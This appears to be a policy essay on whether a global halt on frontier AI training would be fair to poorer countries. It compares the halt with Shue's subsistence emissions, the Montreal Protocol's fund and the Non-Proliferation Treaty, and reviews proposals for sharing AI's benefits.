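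Shue's later article, *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, explains that the distinction was meant to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels. Richer buyers in a market for emission permits could have priced them out of energy altogether.

This worry about price also applies to AI. If a treaty capped the world's AI computing power and sold it to the highest bidder, an American advertising company could easily outbid a Malawian clinic that needs a little of it for translation. Reserving some computing power for basic services would prevent this.

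The analogy with carbon emissions holds only in part. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from a cooking stove or a yacht, so subsistence and luxury emissions use up the same carbon budget. Running an existing translation model, by contrast, adds almost nothing to the chance that a future system escapes human control. That risk comes mainly from training more capable systems, so a limit on training needs no exemption for clinics that use AI unless it unintentionally restricts them.

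The race for more capable systems is not simply a luxury, since it might produce a better malaria vaccine and expensive models tend to become cheap within a few years. But a good purpose doesn't create a right to endanger everyone. Shue's distinction protects a family that does a tiny amount of harm because it has no other way to eat, but it would not protect a government, rich or poor, that wanted to build a superintelligence.

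The protection also applies only to people who have no alternative. Shue now accepts that clean energy can be as affordable as fossil fuel, which weakens the case for subsistence emissions wherever people can get clean energy. Likewise, a clinic that can manage with an adapted version of a current model has no subsistence claim to a stronger one, much as the DDT exemption covers only countries without an affordable substitute.

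### What a halt would cost poorer countries

Many people in the poorest countries are offline and cannot yet use existing AI models, so a stronger model would not directly help them. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* puts internet access at 27% in low-income countries, where a fixed broadband connection costs 31% of average monthly income. In high-income countries, the figures are 93% and 1%.

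The table sorts the main benefits by what is holding them back. The last column is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Benefit | What holds it back now | Likely effect of a frontier halt |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice and tutoring in local languages | Language data, testing, phones, the price of internet access | Small, if developers may adapt present models |
| Diagnosis, crop advice and flood warnings | Local records, equipment, trained staff | Small, if specialised systems stay legal |
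| Cheaper AI of today's quality | More efficient methods and chips | Possibly large |
| New vaccines and medicines | Laboratory work, trials, money and perhaps stronger models | Uncertain |
| Defence against hackers who use AI | Skilled staff, access to restricted models | Mixed: fewer new tools, but fewer new threats |

MIRI's limits would easily allow the work in the first row. The draft requires monitoring of training that takes more than 10²² arithmetic operations and bans training that takes more than 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per internal setting in the model for each fragment of text. Adapting a model with 70 billion settings to Chichewa, using a billion fragments, would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 4% of the monitoring threshold. Anyone could still own 16 advanced chips without supervision. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could do this training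 in a few days.

A national service with millions of users would need more chips, so it would have to run in a monitored centre. That is inconvenient and could become a means of pressure, but it isn't a ban. The draft also explicitly permits AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

Price is a bigger concern. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If cost fell at the same rate, a model that costs $10 million today would cost about $370,000 in three years, which many more governments could afford. The draft would slow that fall by restricting research into more efficient chips and some more efficient training methods. But AI companies would also need far fewer chips for training, and could use the spare ones to run existing models more cheaply. It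 is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

The greatest loss from a halt in AI development could be new medicines. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa. If a halt delayed by five years a vaccine that would prevent half of those deaths, 1.5 million more people would die. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 1.3 billion people, so the halt would still save more African lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If it delayed ten breakthroughs of that size, it would have to cut the chance by more than about 1.2 points.

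Many researchers put the risk of extinction from AI well above either figure, but a halt would remove only part of that risk. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement might fail because of secret projects or countries that refuse to join. The calculation also leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and the income gains AI might bring, which would weaken it.

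People who argue against a halt on behalf of the poor can point out that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that progress against it is slow. *New Global Governance Window* describes withholding available AI tools, such as those for distributing vaccines or raising crop yields, as an injustice in itself. If a pause lasted decades, many people alive today might never get the cures or higher wages that stronger AI would have brought them. The pause could also keep today's leading companies ahead for as long as it lasted.

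But most of the AI services poorer countries have asked for don't need stronger models, and stronger models could hurt their economies. The Center for Global Development cites estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60% of Bangladesh's garment jobs by 2030, and warns that AI threatens call centres in India and the Philippines. Neither India nor the Philippines owns the companies that would profit.

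A halt of a few years seems worthwhile for most poorer countries if it comes with wider use of existing models. A halt of decades is harder to judge, because the benefits lost to delay keep growing while the remaining danger may shrink. The conditions for ending a halt therefore matter a great deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that the more governments expect to gain from AI, the more they should prioritize getting those conditions right, so that they resume development neither too early nor too late.

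### The ozone treaty and the nuclear treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for asking less of poorer countries without giving up the agreement's goal. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years.

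| Duty | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Stop increasing CFC use | 1989 | 1999 |
| End almost all CFC use | 1996 | 2010 |
| End nearly all use of the first substitutes, HCFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

The delay alone did not satisfy China and India, which stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million if other countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors agreed on $965 million for 2024–26, and their shares follow the UN's scale for its own dues.

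Developing countries also help to run the fund. They hold seven of the 14 seats on its committee, and a contested decision needs a two-thirds majority overall, including majorities of both developing and developed countries. The protocol gave developing countries reason to join by offering them money and restricting trade in the chemicals with countries outside it.

The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries would carry over to AI much better than its grace period. The ozone layer could survive ten more years of CFCs from countries that used little. A ten-year exemption from a limit on frontier training would invite companies to move their largest projects to exempt countries, and a single project might cause a catastrophe. Poorer countries could instead get more time to register their chips and write their laws, and richer countries could pay for inspections. CFCs were also easier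 to replace because good substitutes soon became available. Nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence, though present models can do much of what poorer countries need.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a closer parallel to a frontier AI agreement because it restricts a technology that could kill on a global scale. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

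Many developing countries complain that the nuclear powers kept these promises poorly. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed a group that restricted sales of sensitive technology, including to countries that had obeyed the treaty. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty. Much of the technical help that treaty members receive depends on voluntary contributions. The United States and Russia still hold most of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. In 2017, 122 governments, a majority of the world's total, voted in frustration for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

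The exporters had reason to be cautious, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Members have received useful help, for instance with radiotherapy for cancer. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, although India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea acquired weapons outside it. But its promise of technology was too vague for anyone to say how much help would have been enough.

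Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on this treaty's. Their limits are fairer in one respect, because they would also stop the United States and China from building superintelligence. But by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the computing power that the draft would allow. Companies could keep using these models, while a newcomer in Nigeria or Brazil could not train one on the same scale. The two leading countries would therefore keep an advantage that the agreement denied to others, as the nuclear powers did.

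### What current proposals offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that rich countries and companies could share. The first is the means of building AI, such as chips, data and training for engineers, which would do the most to make a poorer country independent but could also spread dangerous capabilities. The second is access to finished models, which is quicker to arrange but can be withdrawn by a company or government. The third is money, which is the most flexible, though rich countries and companies may not provide it. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use any of these benefits for coercion, for example by threatening to cut off a country that votes against them.

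The Windfall Clause is a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions it as an example of deliberate benefit sharing. A frontier halt would make such profits less likely, so the clause could raise very little money just when poorer countries had given something up. Fixed contributions like those to the ozone fund, or a levy on computing power, would be more reliable.

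Proposals for shared computing power are more compatible with a halt. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests that India's public supercomputers could host models in many languages and give partner countries credits to use them. It also suggests pooling patents, as drug makers have done to widen access to medicines. A country without frontier developers would get tools it could adapt without taking part in the race. The World Internet Conference proposes AI development funds, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets for building their skills. It also proposes giving people affected by frontier models a right to supervise how developers manage the risks, though this right would have little effect without inspectors.

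Plans to build frontier AI jointly offer much less to countries outside the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a project led by the United States and its allies, whose members would use the model online or receive copies through licensed organisations. It leaves open whether the Global South should also get access, giving moral arguments in favour but no guaranteed share. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares such projects with a purely American effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at most mental work. It considers an international project more legitimate and more likely to lead to formal benefit sharing. Even so, people in countries outside the project, such as Malawi, would bear the risk of whatever its members built.

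Treaty drafters often treat benefits mainly as a way to get countries to sign. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that past security agreements used benefits to persuade countries to join and stay. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that could offer AI resources to countries without frontier developers and use trade as an incentive. It acknowledges that benefit sharing matters for other reasons too. Those reasons are important for poorer countries because a scheme designed only to get signatures would give little to a country whose signature nobody needs.

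Training officials and reporting AI accidents are smaller steps that could come sooner. Experts surveyed by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* thought these were among the most feasible forms of near-term cooperation, partly because neither requires companies to reveal sensitive details. These steps would give poorer countries skills and earlier warnings, but no power to stop a dangerous project.

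MIRI's draft agreement would give poorer countries the most protection but the vaguest benefits. Every member could request a surprise inspection and send staff to the division that controls research. Members would also have access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but the draft doesn't specify how much. A member would get a seat on the governing council only if the United States and China agreed. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly.

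Two governments could keep the power to stop a dangerous training run, because stopping one requires speed. Raising the limit is rarely as urgent and would expose every country to the danger again, so it could require the consent of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of those without them. The ozone fund's committee similarly needs a majority of its developing-country members to make a decision.
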